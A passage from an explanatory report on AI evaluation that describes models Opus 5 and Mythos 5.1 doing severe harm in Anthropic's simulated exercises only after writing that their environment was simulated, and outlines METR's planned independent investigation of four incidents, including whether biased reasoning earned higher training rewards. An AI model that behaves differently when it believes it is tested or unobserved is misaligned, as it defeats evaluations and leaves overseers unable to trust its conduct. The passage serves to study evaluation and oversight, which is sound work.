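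A model that suspects it is being tested may behave carefully because someone is watching, or carelessly because nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing that their environment was simulated. A test that measures only the rate of harm therefore can't show whether a model has lost the fault or has only changed its view of whether the environment is simulated.

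### The investigation still to come

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

METR does not seem to have published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR documents about Anthropic could be mistaken for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If METR's access extends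 to the training rewards, it could check whether episodes with biased reasoning earned more than other attempts at the same task, a comparison that Anthropic has not reported.
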